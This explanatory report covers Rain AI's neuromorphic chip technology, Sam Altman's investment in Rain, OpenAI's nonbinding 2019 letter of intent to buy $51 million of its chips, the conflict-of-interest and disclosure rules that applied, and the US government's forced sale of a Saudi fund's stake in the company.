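# Rain AI, Sam Altman's investment and OpenAI's 2019 letter of intent to buy its chips

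## Rain AI, Altman's two roles and the rules on conflicts of interest

In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on chips from Rain AI, a small start-up. Such a letter states that two parties mean to make a deal, but usually doesn't bind them to make it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested his own money in Rain in 2018. Wired made the letter public in December 2023, days after Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced a Saudi-backed fund to sell its stake in Rain. The Information later reported that OpenAI never bought any of the chips.

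Whether such a deal made sense for OpenAI, whatever it did for Altman, depends partly on what Rain had to sell in 2019.

### What Rain set out to build

Gordon Wilson, Juan Claudio Nino and Jack Kendall founded Rain AI in 2017 as Rain Neuromorphics, according to AIM Research's *Rain AI's Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles*. They started in Gainesville, Florida, where Nino works as a university materials scientist, and later moved to the San Francisco area. The old name referred to the company's product, a neuromorphic chip, which aims to use less energy by copying features of the brain. Rain was most interested in the brain's ability to store information and compute with it in the same place.

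In most ordinary computer chips, memory sits millimetres to centimetres from the processor cores, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Data has to travel that distance before the processor can use it. This is a serious problem for neural networks, whose computation is mostly multiplication by stored numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of inputs by a large table of weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. For each multiplication, the chip has to fetch a weight from memory and carry it to an arithmetic unit.

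Fetching data from off-chip memory takes far more energy than computing with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one 64-bit fetch at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Sixty-four bits hold four weights at the common 16-bit precision, so fetching one weight takes roughly 325 to 650 picojoules. These figures come from an older generation of chips, and only their order of magnitude matters here.

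The delay comes from the same traffic. Patel and Singh use a standard bound, the roofline model:

speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, and I is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip uses every two-byte weight in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations per two bytes, so I is about 1. If memory delivers two trillion bytes a second, the chip performs about two trillion operations a second, even if P is higher. The weights of Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized open model, fill 140 gigabytes, so each token takes about 70 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

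Operators can reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. Training has the same advantage because the chip processes many examples in parallel. Keeping the weights in place should therefore save less energy in training than in text generation, yet Rain's boldest energy claim was about training.

Rain's early answer was the memristor, an electrical component whose conductance (how easily current flows through it) a voltage pulse can change and which then keeps its new value. Wilson described memristors to Reuters as artificial synapses that let processing and memory happen in one place, as Lee (2022), in *Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding*, reported. The physics is simple enough. Store each weight as a conductance G and apply each input as a voltage V. By Ohm's law the current through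 a memristor is G × V, which is the multiplication. Currents that meet on one wire add up, which is the addition. The current at output k is therefore

I_k = Σ_j G_kj V_j

and the circuit has multiplied a whole table of weights by a list of inputs in a single step, without moving a weight anywhere.

The usual layout is a grid, or crossbar, with a memristor at each crossing. It joins every input to every output, so doubling the layer's width quadruples the area. Kendall, Pantone and Nino wrote in *Deep Learning in Memristive Nanowire Networks* (2020) that this held crossbars to fewer than a thousand neurons. They proposed laying a random mat of tiny wires, each with a metal core and a memristive shell, over a silicon chip that holds the neurons. The mat joins each neuron to only some of the others, as in a brain. They estimated that one large chip could carry 24 million neurons with 100 connections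 each.

They had tested the design in simulation. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, their six-layer network got 1.61 per cent wrong, against 1.48 per cent for an ordinary software network. With two layers the gap was wider, at 3.9 per cent against 1.62. They acknowledged that the simulation used an idealised memristor. The design could take only one training example at a time, because each electrode holds one voltage. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI companies train their models, gets much of its efficiency from processing many examples at once.

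Training an analogue circuit is the harder half of the problem. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network, and in analogue hardware that usually means a second circuit whose small imperfections pile up from layer to layer. Engineers can convert the signals to digital form between layers to stop this, but the conversion eats much of the power they hoped to save. Kendall, Pantone and colleagues (2020), in *Training End-to-End Analog Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation*, offered a way round. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, was a co-author. The circuit first settles with only the inputs applied. Then small currents, of a strength set by a factor β, nudge the outputs towards the right answer, and the circuit settles again. Each memristor's conductance should change in proportion to

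−(1/β) × [(voltage drop after the nudge)² − (voltage drop before it)²]

so each component can learn from the voltage across itself, with no separate backward circuit. It is an elegant result, and they proved that it gives the correct gradient as the nudge shrinks towards zero. Their test of it was tiny. Simulating the circuit was so slow that they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons for a week, and it misread 3.43 per cent of the digits. They named reliable control of real memristors as probably the main challenge left.

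Both papers came out in 2020, after OpenAI had signed the letter. Rain Neuromorphics (2022) dated the tape-out of its first working prototype, when the finished design goes to the factory, to 2021. When OpenAI signed, it was expressing interest in a research programme, and Rain had no chip on sale yet.

Rain's public claims went well beyond these experiments. In the same 2022 announcement, the company said its processor had 1,000 times the energy efficiency of the best processors of the day. By late 2023 it was claiming 100 times the computing power of GPUs and 10,000 times their energy efficiency in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*. The larger number may come from a memristor training method that Suhas Kumar, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories who had published with Kendall, presented at a conference in *MADEM* (2023). Kumar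 wrote that the method "promises over four orders of magnitude energy advantages" over digital approaches (a factor of more than 10,000). But this was a projection to scaled-up problems, not a measurement on a commercial chip. The claimed number of neurons also rose, from four million per square centimetre in the nanowire paper to more than ten million in Rain's entry in the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that backed it.

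Rain eventually got a different kind of chip working. In an interview from around 2025, Cerebral Valley's *Agents need faster chips*, the company's engineers described Puget Sound, a prototype that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made on its 6-nanometre process. It used digital compute-in-memory, which does ordinary digital arithmetic next to the stored weights, without analogue currents. The engineers said the prototype had validated the core technology, and they planned a commercial chip for 2026. Rain all but closed before it could sell one.

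A laboratory with large computing bills had good reason to want a chip like Rain's in 2019, but little evidence that it would get one. Patel and Singh also identify memory as the main constraint on language-model hardware, and they rate processing in or near memory as the most promising near-term response. However, they judge neuromorphic chips not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. On-chip storage takes up area and energy, and *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) argues that digital neuromorphic chips have replaced the old memory limit with a new one.

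### Altman on both sides of the deal

Altman ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. In 2018 he led Rain's seed round (a start-up's first substantial outside investment), and Rain joined Y Combinator afterwards. He personally invested more than $1 million, according to Data Center Dynamics, summarising Wired. He had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so he had ties to both companies from the moment he invested. He became OpenAI's chief executive in March 2019, and OpenAI signed the letter the same year.

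Altman's stake in Rain was public by 2022. Rain's announcement of its next funding round, which the Saudi-backed fund led, listed him among its investors as "co-founder and CEO of OpenAI". It also listed Scott Gray, a research engineer at OpenAI. Altman told Reuters that Rain's approach "could vastly reduce the costs of creating powerful AI models". Lee's report introduced him as a well-known investor and AI researcher and did not mention OpenAI. Neither the announcement nor the report mentioned OpenAI's letter of intent to buy Rain's chips.

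OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors, and capped the returns that investors and employees could earn. Any excess would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. When OpenAI announced the plan, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

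Those safeguards address the risk that directors might favour the partnership's profits over the mission. A director's stake in a supplier poses a different risk, which the published rule does not cover. Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI, which satisfied the voting rule. It also meant that if OpenAI overpaid for Rain's chips, he stood to gain as a Rain shareholder without losing anything as an OpenAI shareholder. However, his reputation and career depended far more on OpenAI than on a seed investment, and an early backer who understood the technology was well placed to spot a useful supplier.

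### Conflict, disclosure and recusal

A person has a conflict of interest when they could gain personally from a decision they make for an organisation. They can have one without having done anything wrong or even been tempted to. People who invest widely and also run companies often have conflicts of interest.

Under the law and ordinary good practice, people with a conflict of interest are expected to handle it. Disclosure means telling a particular audience (the board, investors, regulators or the public) about a personal interest. Telling one audience does not inform the others. The nanowire paper, for example, tells readers in a first-page note that Kendall and Nino co-owned Rain, that Pantone worked there, and that all three had a financial interest in the technology. Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. The two work together, since colleagues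 cannot ask someone to stay out of a decision over a stake they don't know about.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, as it stood in 2019, a contract between a corporation and a company in which one of its directors or officers had a financial interest was not void for that reason alone. One way to protect such a contract was to tell the board the material facts and have a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith. Another was to show that the deal was fair to the corporation. Directors and officers also owe a duty of loyalty, which for a nonprofit means putting its charitable purpose ahead of their own gain.

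### Who had to report what

Item 404 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires listed companies to disclose certain related-party transactions, which are deals between an organisation and a person or company with close ties to its leaders or owners. The rule did not apply to OpenAI, which was a private company in 2019. It covers transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer or large shareholder has a material interest, and it includes "currently proposed" transactions as well as completed ones. A listed company in OpenAI's place might well have had to report a $51 million letter of intent. That would have depended on whether a nonbinding letter counted as a proposed transaction and on how much of Rain Altman owned, because the rule exempts an interest that consists only of a holding below 10 per cent.

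The rules for nonprofits did apply, and they are looser. Federal tax law forbids a charity to channel its earnings to insiders, and it taxes insiders who take more from a deal than they give. It does not require a written conflict policy, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes a sample. Under the sample policy, a person with an interest in a deal discloses it and leaves the meeting before the discussion and vote. The directors with no interest in it then decide whether a better deal is available elsewhere. A nonprofit must state on its public annual return, Form 990, whether it has a conflict policy, whether its leaders have to disclose their interests each year, and whether it monitors compliance.

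Individual deals go on Schedule L of the same return. For purchases from an insider's company, the reporting thresholds depend mainly on money paid during the year, and the 2019 form covered only companies in which insiders or their families controlled more than 35 per cent. OpenAI paid Rain nothing for chips, and a seed investor rarely holds that much. California's yearly form for registered charities is broader. It covers contracts and other financial transactions with any company in which a director or officer has a financial interest, but a nonbinding letter is hard to describe as either. On the facts now public, OpenAI almost certainly had no duty to report the letter in a public filing. But Altman's duty of loyalty applied even before any purchase, and he needed to tell the other members of OpenAI's board in 2019.

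## What leaked documents and company statements show about the chip letter

The letter stayed private for four years, until Wired reported on it in early December 2023, based on a copy of the letter and documents that Rain had given to investors. OpenAI was to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available, but the letter did not oblige it to buy them. OpenAI confirmed that it had signed the letter, and The Information reported the same figure in 2026, so the evidence for the basic terms is very strong for a leak.

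In the investor documents, Rain said its first chips could ship as early as October 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported. According to The Decoder, Rain also said it had been in talks to sell chips to Google, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Those talks don't show that any of the companies intended to buy, and OpenAI is the only possible customer for which a figure has been published.

Deal documents from Rain's 2022 funding round used that figure and cited both Altman's personal investment and OpenAI's letter as reasons to back the company. A customer's interest normally reassures investors because the customer has no stake in the supplier and so no motive to flatter it, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned part of Rain. The documents mentioned both facts, so Prosperity7, the Saudi-backed venture fund that led the round, could take the connection into account.

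### Two descriptions of one letter

Wired's headline was that OpenAI had "agreed to buy" the chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig repeated this in *OpenAI Agreed to Buy $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup* (2023), because Wired's article had quoted one of its lawyers. Business Insider India went further with the headline *OpenAI is paying out $51 million to a chip startup* (2023), which described the plan as a payment, though the article mentioned a letter of intent. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO's Reinstatement Raises Concerns Over $51 Million AI Chip Deal* said the letter had "committed OpenAI to the substantial investment". Both claims were wrong, since OpenAI had bought no chips and had no obligation to buy any.

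OpenAI's account makes the letter seem minor. A spokesperson told Wired, as quoted by AIPressRoom, that the company had signed it more than four years earlier "to engage in discussions regarding a written agreement". She said OpenAI had "not proceeded with next steps" but was open to future discussions with Rain.

Wired and OpenAI were describing the same letter, which set out a $51 million purchase but left OpenAI free not to make it. Wired's headline mentioned the purchase without saying that OpenAI could back out, while OpenAI's statement mentioned that freedom but left out the purchase and its price. The companies wouldn't have needed to put a price in a letter just to arrange a meeting. OpenAI's statement more accurately describes what it owed Rain, though Wired's headline better explains why Rain wanted the letter.

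OpenAI's letter of intent with Rain concerned a chip that did not yet exist. The outcome of a letter of intent often differs greatly from its original terms, even when both companies are large and the industry is watching. For example, Nvidia's letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

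Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*, quotes a person with knowledge of the agreement who said that it also depended on a successful pilot of the chips. The same person said this condition was why OpenAI never bought any. Before OpenAI spent anything, Rain had to finish a chip, the chip had to pass a trial, and the two companies had to sign a proper contract. The pilot condition rests on one unnamed source, but it is unsurprising, because few buyers would spend $51 million on an untested processor. It is not publicly known whether Rain ever ran a pilot for OpenAI. The chip may have failed its trial, or Rain may never have got far enough to hold one.

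### How an unused order can benefit an investor

OpenAI risked almost nothing by signing the letter. This is a good defence against the charge that Altman spent OpenAI's money on his own investment, but it is weaker evidence that he had nothing to gain.

OpenAI's letter was for $51 million, about twice what Rain raised in its 2022 round. That round raised $25 million, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried. The Decoder describes a round of $33 million, which is most likely the total Rain had raised by April 2022. If so, the letter was for about one and a half times that total, and more than six times the roughly $8 million Rain had raised before the 2022 round.

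The order was tiny relative to the wider chip market. The Decoder points out that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $14.51 billion in a single quarter of 2023, about 285 times OpenAI's planned purchase. The order was more significant for OpenAI in 2019, at roughly a twentieth of the $1 billion Microsoft invested in it that year.

Investors value a young company on the sales they expect it to make, so a letter from a well-known customer can raise its price long before any sale. Here is a hypothetical example, with invented figures. An early backer owns 5 per cent of a chip company, and new investors would value the company at $90 million before they put in any cash. The backer's stake is worth $4.5 million. The company then shows the new investors a $51 million letter of intent, and they raise their valuation to $110 million. The stake is now worth $5.5 million. In general,

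gain = share owned × rise in valuation

so a 5 per cent holder gains $1 million for each $20 million that the letter adds to the valuation. Issuing new shares does not cancel the gain. If the investors put in $25 million at the higher price, the backer's share shrinks to about 4.1 per cent, but of a company now worth $135 million, and that is still $5.5 million. The customer has bought nothing, and the backer is $1 million richer on paper.

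Altman's percentage stake in Rain is not public, and nobody has shown that the letter raised the company's valuation. Investors might have paid the same price for the technology and Altman's name alone. But the 2022 deal documents listed the letter among the reasons to invest, which suggests it made some difference. Any gain on paper would become money only if someone bought the shares, and Rain's later history makes it unlikely that Altman ever profited.

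### The failed round and the search for a buyer

Rain continued to raise money after Wired's story. *Rain AI* (Chowdhry, 2024) reported that Epic Venture Partners invested $8.1 million in May 2024. The investment was part of a $25 million extension to Rain's Series A, the funding round that follows the seed round. William Passo was chief executive by then.

That November, Altman was personally pitching Rain to OpenAI's investors, according to an unnamed source in the New York Post's *Sam Altman seeks backers for AI chipmaker to challenge Nvidia*. Rain wanted $150 million at a valuation of roughly $600 million. At that valuation, the hypothetical 5 per cent stake would have been worth about $30 million on paper.

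If the source was right, this is arguably a more troubling use of Altman's position than the letter. OpenAI's investors had good reason to keep its chief executive happy, and he was asking them to invest at a high valuation in a company he partly owned. But people who back start-ups often introduce them to other investors, and these investors were professionals who could judge the deal for themselves. They were apparently also free to refuse, since the round collapsed. AIM Research repeats the Post's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

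Rain, which had been hoping for $150 million, then looked for a $3 million bridge loan to keep it going until it found something better. Meanwhile, it explored a sale. Telecomlive's *Chip startup Rain AI backed by Sam Altman up for sale*, which summarises a later Post story, listed OpenAI among the potential buyers and described weeks of talks without an offer.

Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, gives the fullest account of those talks. She dates the start of Rain's trouble to "last February", which must mean February 2025 because the layoffs she describes came in June 2025. Her article came out on or about 6 August 2026. A website that tracks company deals logged the news on 6 August, and the same newsletter covers second-quarter company results and advertises an event on Wednesday 23 September, which matches the 2026 calendar.

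Two people with knowledge of the discussions told her that Rain was struggling to raise money that month and began to consider selling the company, its intellectual property or its staff's services. It talked to several people at OpenAI, including Richard Ho, then head of hardware. Ho said he was not interested in the intellectual property, which ruled out an acquisition, but he might want some of the people. Rain's executives were then told to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and list their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI didn't pursue the hires. Rain laid off nearly all its employees in June 2025.

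OpenAI neither rescued Altman's investment at a generous price nor bought the desperate company cheaply, the two things a sceptic might suspect him of wanting from these talks. Rain was out of money and had failed to find another buyer, so OpenAI could hardly have hoped for a better chance at a cheap takeover, but it let the company go under. Altman may have wanted a deal until Ho talked him out of it. Palazzolo's sources don't rule this out, because they describe what OpenAI did and not what Altman hoped for. But the outcome is poor evidence that he could, or would, make OpenAI look after Rain. Palazzolo contrasts Rain with the chipmaker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, two other Altman investments that have benefited from doing business with OpenAI.

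### The patents

A few months after the layoffs, OpenAI bought a number of Rain's patents after all. Palazzolo could not learn the price. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on an anonymous website, says that US patent office records show 17 patents passing from Rain to OpenAI's operating company on 21 October 2025. The site is a weak source, but the date fits the order of events Palazzolo gives. PatentVest's July 2026 analysis, *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, counts 16. The difference may arise because PatentVest groups related filings into families.

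By PatentVest's count, OpenAI owns 69 patent families, and nearly a quarter of them came from Rain. Rain's patents date back to 2018 and cover two generations of chip, with a change of direction between them. The purchase is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with Ho's lack of interest. A patent can be useful even if the technology it covers is poor, because its owner can use it to fend off a rival's lawsuit. Patents from a defunct company may also have been cheap. OpenAI has not publicly explained the purchase.

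Several accounts describe this sale as a takeover of the whole company. Signalbase's *OpenAI Acquires Rain AI in Undisclosed Deal* (2026) dates the takeover to 6 August 2026 and says Rain's team joined OpenAI's engineering work, but Rain had laid off nearly all of that team fourteen months earlier. The news came out in August 2026, and the tracker seems to have mistaken that for the date of a takeover. PatentVest dates the takeover to 2024, when Rain was raising money from Epic and seeking $150 million more.

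The mistake matters because it affects what Altman stood to gain. In an acquisition, the buyer would have paid Rain's shareholders, including Altman, for their shares. When a failing company sells its patents, the money goes to the company, which has to pay its creditors before its shareholders, so Altman may well have received nothing. Even so, the patent sale is the only time OpenAI is publicly known to have paid Rain. It raises the same questions as the letter about what Altman told the board and whether he stayed out of the decision, but it has received far less attention.

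### What the documents leave out

Published accounts of the 2019 letter do not name who signed it for OpenAI. If Altman did, he endorsed a supplier he partly owned on OpenAI's behalf and did not recuse himself. The letter looks more like ordinary hardware scouting if a colleague signed it after studying Rain's technology, although an employee who knew about Altman's stake would hardly have been neutral.

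It is also unclear who proposed the deal. Rain had the most to gain from it, and founders routinely ask their investors for introductions to possible customers. The deal would be harder to defend if Altman had suggested both the idea and the $51 million figure.

The leaked documents also cannot show whether OpenAI's board knew in 2019 about both Altman's stake in Rain and the letter. Prosperity7, an investor in Rain, learned about both in 2022 because they helped to sell Rain's shares. OpenAI's directors had no reason to see the papers Prosperity7 received. Evidence of what the directors knew would have to come from OpenAI's own records or from people who sat on the board at the time.

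## What official statements and press reports show about the forced Saudi sale

Prosperity7, the Saudi-backed fund that led Rain's 2022 funding round, had sold its shares by the end of November 2023. On 30 November, Bloomberg reported that the US government had made it sell. The instruction came from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The law requires CFIUS to keep its cases confidential, so the public evidence comes from press reports, leaked investor documents and CFIUS's annual statistics, which help to date the decision.

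### How CFIUS reviews a minority stake

CFIUS long reviewed investments that could give a foreigner control of an American company, and a 2018 law extended its reach to some smaller stakes. According to a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), a smaller stake is covered if the company is involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain access to important unpublished technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in major decisions about the technology or data. An investor who leads a start-up's funding round often asks for a board seat, so even a stake of a few per cent can fall under review. It is not public whether Prosperity7 had a board seat at Rain.

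CFIUS uses export-control lists to define critical technology, which includes goods that the Commerce Department controls for national security reasons under international agreements. The department's list includes "neural network integrated circuits". In 2022, Rain Neuromorphics described its chip as "a fully analog neural network", which sounds very close to that entry, but the chip's official classification is not public.

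Notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most investors, but many do so because it does not normally reopen a deal it has cleared. Notification is compulsory for some investments in critical technology, and when an investor largely owned by a foreign government takes 25 per cent or more of the votes in a company of this kind. The Saudi state owns nearly all of Aramco, Prosperity7's ultimate parent, but the size of Prosperity7's stake in Rain is unknown.

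CFIUS can also open a case itself, even after the investor has paid. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022, officials look for unreported deals in news stories, commercial databases and tips from the public. That year they put 84 such deals before the committee, which asked for a filing in 11.

Once CFIUS accepts a full notice, it has 45 days to review the deal and can add a 45-day investigation. It may clear the deal with or without safeguards, such as limits on sharing technical information or a government-approved security officer. If CFIUS finds no adequate safeguard, the companies can withdraw their notice and abandon the deal. If they don't, CFIUS can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

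These are the results for 2022 and 2023:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full notices | 286 | 233 |
| Notices that CFIUS investigated | 162 | 128 |
| Notices cleared with safeguards | 41 | 35 |
| Notices withdrawn, including those filed again | 88 | 57 |
| Deals abandoned over security objections or safeguards | 12 | 9 |
| Deals abandoned for commercial reasons | 8 | 5 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 0 |

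CFIUS effectively stopped only about 4 per cent of the deals notified to it in each year, according to the law firm White & Case. Safeguards are much more common, so if CFIUS fully reviewed Prosperity7's investment, probably either it found safeguards inadequate or Prosperity7 refused them.

The absence of presidential decisions suggests that Prosperity7 agreed to sell its stake. An investor that already owns the shares can abandon the deal only by selling them. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2023, investors can agree to sell everything instead of having their case go to the president, usually by withdrawing the notice. The sale can still fairly be called forced, because Prosperity7 probably knew that the alternative was a possible public order from the White House.

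### The evidence for the sale

Prosperity7's investment is beyond dispute, because Rain announced it in February 2022 and Lee reported it at the time.

The evidence for the government's role is weaker. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CFIUS had told the fund to unwind the deal at some point in the previous year. Bloomberg named the Silicon Valley firm Grep VC as the buyer, based on PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments. The price is not public. Altman, Rain, Prosperity7 and Grep VC did not reply to Bloomberg's questions.

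Other outlets mostly repeated this account. Clarke, in *CFIUS review leads to AI startup losing Saudi backing*, added that Rain's LinkedIn page no longer named Prosperity7 among its investors. This supports the report of a sale but doesn't show who demanded it. The list Clarke quotes doesn't name Grep VC either, though Rain may not have meant it to be complete.

Wired published the strongest evidence a few days later, when it reported that Rain's own investor documents described the fund's forced removal. Rain had little reason to invent a story that would worry potential investors, so there is little doubt that the government required the sale.

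CFIUS neither confirmed nor explained the forced sale. In a statement printed by Reuters (2023), the Treasury said that CFIUS does not comment on transactions "that it may or may not be reviewing", and that it was committed to taking all necessary actions to protect national security. The Treasury gives much the same answer to every enquiry, so the statement does not indicate whether CFIUS forced the sale.

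The instruction to sell most likely came in the winter of 2022–23, though this is a guess based partly on CFIUS's statistics. CFIUS counted four notices from Saudi investors in 2022 and none in 2023, and it counts a refiled notice as a new one. If Prosperity7's case went through a full review and CFIUS counted it as Saudi, the committee must have accepted the last notice by the end of 2022, and the 90 days would have run out around the end of March 2023. Bloomberg's sources placed the instruction within the year before 30 November 2023.

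This estimate could be wrong, because Prosperity7 may have invested through a company registered in another country or agreed to sell after informal contact with officials. But the gap of at least nine months between Rain's announcement and the instruction suggests that CFIUS took up the case after the deal had closed. A notice filed before the announcement would normally have led to a decision by mid-2022, unless the investors had withdrawn and filed again.

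### Why CFIUS may have objected

The usual explanation is that officials feared a Gulf investor with close Chinese ties could pass American chip technology to China. The US had banned sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. Bloomberg points to Aramco's investment of billions of dollars in China's energy sector and to a currency-swap agreement worth about $7 billion that China and Saudi Arabia signed in November 2023.

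CFIUS's criteria make this plausible. The committee considers whether a foreign government controls the investor, whether the investor has significant ties to third parties who might harm US security, and whether the deal could help those parties get technology. It also lists integrated circuit design as a sensitive business. In September 2022, seven months after Rain announced the round, President Biden ordered CFIUS to pay closer attention to American technological leadership.

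However, some of the evidence for the China explanation, including the currency swap and the export rules that Clarke and Reuters mention, dates from after the decision was probably made. The US extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to some Middle Eastern countries in August 2023 and tightened its rules again in October. These rules show that Washington was worried about the Gulf as a route to China, but they can't have caused a decision made the previous winter. Clarke also goes too far in treating the sale as part of an "exclusion of Saudi Arabia from investments in US-based AI companies", since one forced sale doesn't amount to a general ban.

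Press reports also mentioned contact between Rain and the Saudi government as a possible reason for the forced sale. This contact could have worried CFIUS even without any Chinese connection, because Saudi Arabia wants a large AI industry of its own. But some contact is expected when a state oil company's fund leads a start-up's funding round, and the details of the contact between Rain and the Saudis are not public.

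Lawyers who handle such cases told Wired that they could not recall an earlier Saudi deal that CFIUS had blocked completely. This is weak evidence that policy had changed, because there had been few Saudi cases to block. Saudi investors filed only seven notices from 2021 to 2023. If CFIUS stopped them at its general rate of about 4 per cent, it would block roughly one Saudi deal a decade. Lawyers also hear only about their own cases and those that leak. However, the risk of a block was probably higher than average for a state-owned investor in AI chips.

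Baidu, the Chinese search company, had also made a small investment in Rain, apparently without objection from officials. This weakens the China explanation, because a Chinese shareholder looks like a more obvious target if officials wanted to keep Rain's technology from China. The rights that came with each investment probably explain the difference. The rules for minority stakes don't cover a small shareholder of any nationality unless it has a board seat, access to technical information or a say over the technology. Prosperity7 led a much larger round and had a better chance of obtaining such rights. But the terms of both investments are private, and CFIUS may never have examined Baidu's.

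Schwartz (2025) argues in the law review article *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence* that Saudi Arabia will have to choose between American and Chinese AI. She predicts that it will choose America because it needs American chips and protection against Iran. Her examples include the Emirati firm G42, which sold its stake in the Chinese company ByteDance under US pressure, and the head of Alat, a Saudi state-owned company, who said he would divest from China if the US required it.

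Schwartz's best evidence about Prosperity7 weakens her own prediction. In 2024, the fund became the only foreign investor in Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up that hopes to rival OpenAI. Officials couldn't have known about this when they reviewed Rain, but it makes their supposed fear look more reasonable in hindsight. A fund with a seat at an American chip company and a stake in a Chinese AI developer would be well placed to pass technical knowledge from one to the other. The investment also suggests that losing Rain did not deter Prosperity7 from investing in China. Schwartz concedes that Saudi Arabia has long dealt with rival powers at once, which makes her confident prediction hard to accept.

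### US policy since the sale

The US has since become more welcoming to Gulf money. In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for a faster route for investors from allied and partner countries, provided they keep their distance from America's adversaries. The US Treasury's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions* describes one result, a programme that collects information from frequent investors in advance to shorten later reviews. The programme doesn't exempt anyone from review, and the Treasury was still deciding who would qualify when it wrote the document.

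The law that covered Rain is still in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, updated in August 2026, lists certain minority stakes in critical-technology companies among the deals the committee can review.

Aramco has meanwhile moved further into AI. In October 2025 it acquired a significant minority stake in Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025). Three months later, Aramco Ventures, which owns Prosperity7, joined a $110 million funding round for Neurophos, an American start-up whose AI chips compute with light. Cooley's *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A* (2026) lists Microsoft's venture fund among the other investors.

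Neurophos is the closest available comparison with Rain, as it is also a young American company with an unusual AI chip and money from the same Saudi parent. The investment shows that Washington has not shut Aramco out of AI chips. But Gates Frontier led the round, and Aramco Ventures was one of several participants. It may have accepted a stake without the rights that trigger a CFIUS review. The change in policy probably helped, though the deal might have gone through in 2022 as well.

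### The link to Altman

No published evidence suggests that CFIUS was concerned with Altman's stake in Rain or with OpenAI's $51 million letter of intent. CFIUS reviews only how foreign investment affects national security. Altman is an American investor, and the letter was between two American companies, so neither could have brought Rain under review.

Rain's technology and Prosperity7's Saudi ownership are enough to explain the case. OpenAI's letter of intent could also have mattered indirectly, though this is speculation. CFIUS considers a company's place in the supply chain, and a possible supplier to OpenAI might have looked more sensitive than an unknown start-up. Officials could have known about the letter because Prosperity7's deal documents mentioned it.

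Reporters understandably connected the stories. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, Bloomberg reported that he had travelled to the Middle East to raise billions of dollars for a chip venture, code-named Tigris, to compete with Nvidia. News of the forced sale and the letter followed within weeks.

If CFIUS acted in the winter of 2022–23, it did so long before these reports about Tigris, so Altman's fundraising is unlikely to have prompted the decision. The decision could more easily have influenced his fundraising, since it gave anyone seeking Gulf money for an American chip company an example of CFIUS removing a Gulf investor from one. As an early backer of Rain, Altman had good reason to know about it.

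Bloomberg could not establish whether Rain was involved in Tigris or whether Altman was still active in Rain. A connection would have mattered to OpenAI because Altman would have been raising billions for a venture that might buy from or acquire a company he partly owned, while running a laboratory that was a likely customer of both.

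## What testimony, court exhibits and inquiries show about disclosure

Rain told prospective investors in its 2022 deal documents that Altman owned part of the company and that OpenAI had a letter of intent to buy its chips. Rain also disclosed his stake in a public announcement that year, but the letter became public only when Wired reported it in December 2023. Nobody has published a record of what OpenAI's board was told in 2019.

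Disclosure to OpenAI's board matters most, because the board could have told Altman to stay out of the deal or asked whether another supplier was better. Disclosure to Rain's investors did not protect OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. When the letter came out a few weeks later, some people linked the dismissal to his investments, according to DailyAI (2023), which did not name these people. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that directors in 2023 were uneasy about how little they knew of his start-up holdings, according to a summary in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Some who voted to remove him reportedly felt that they couldn't judge what he stood to gain from OpenAI's deals because he had not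 made proper disclosures.

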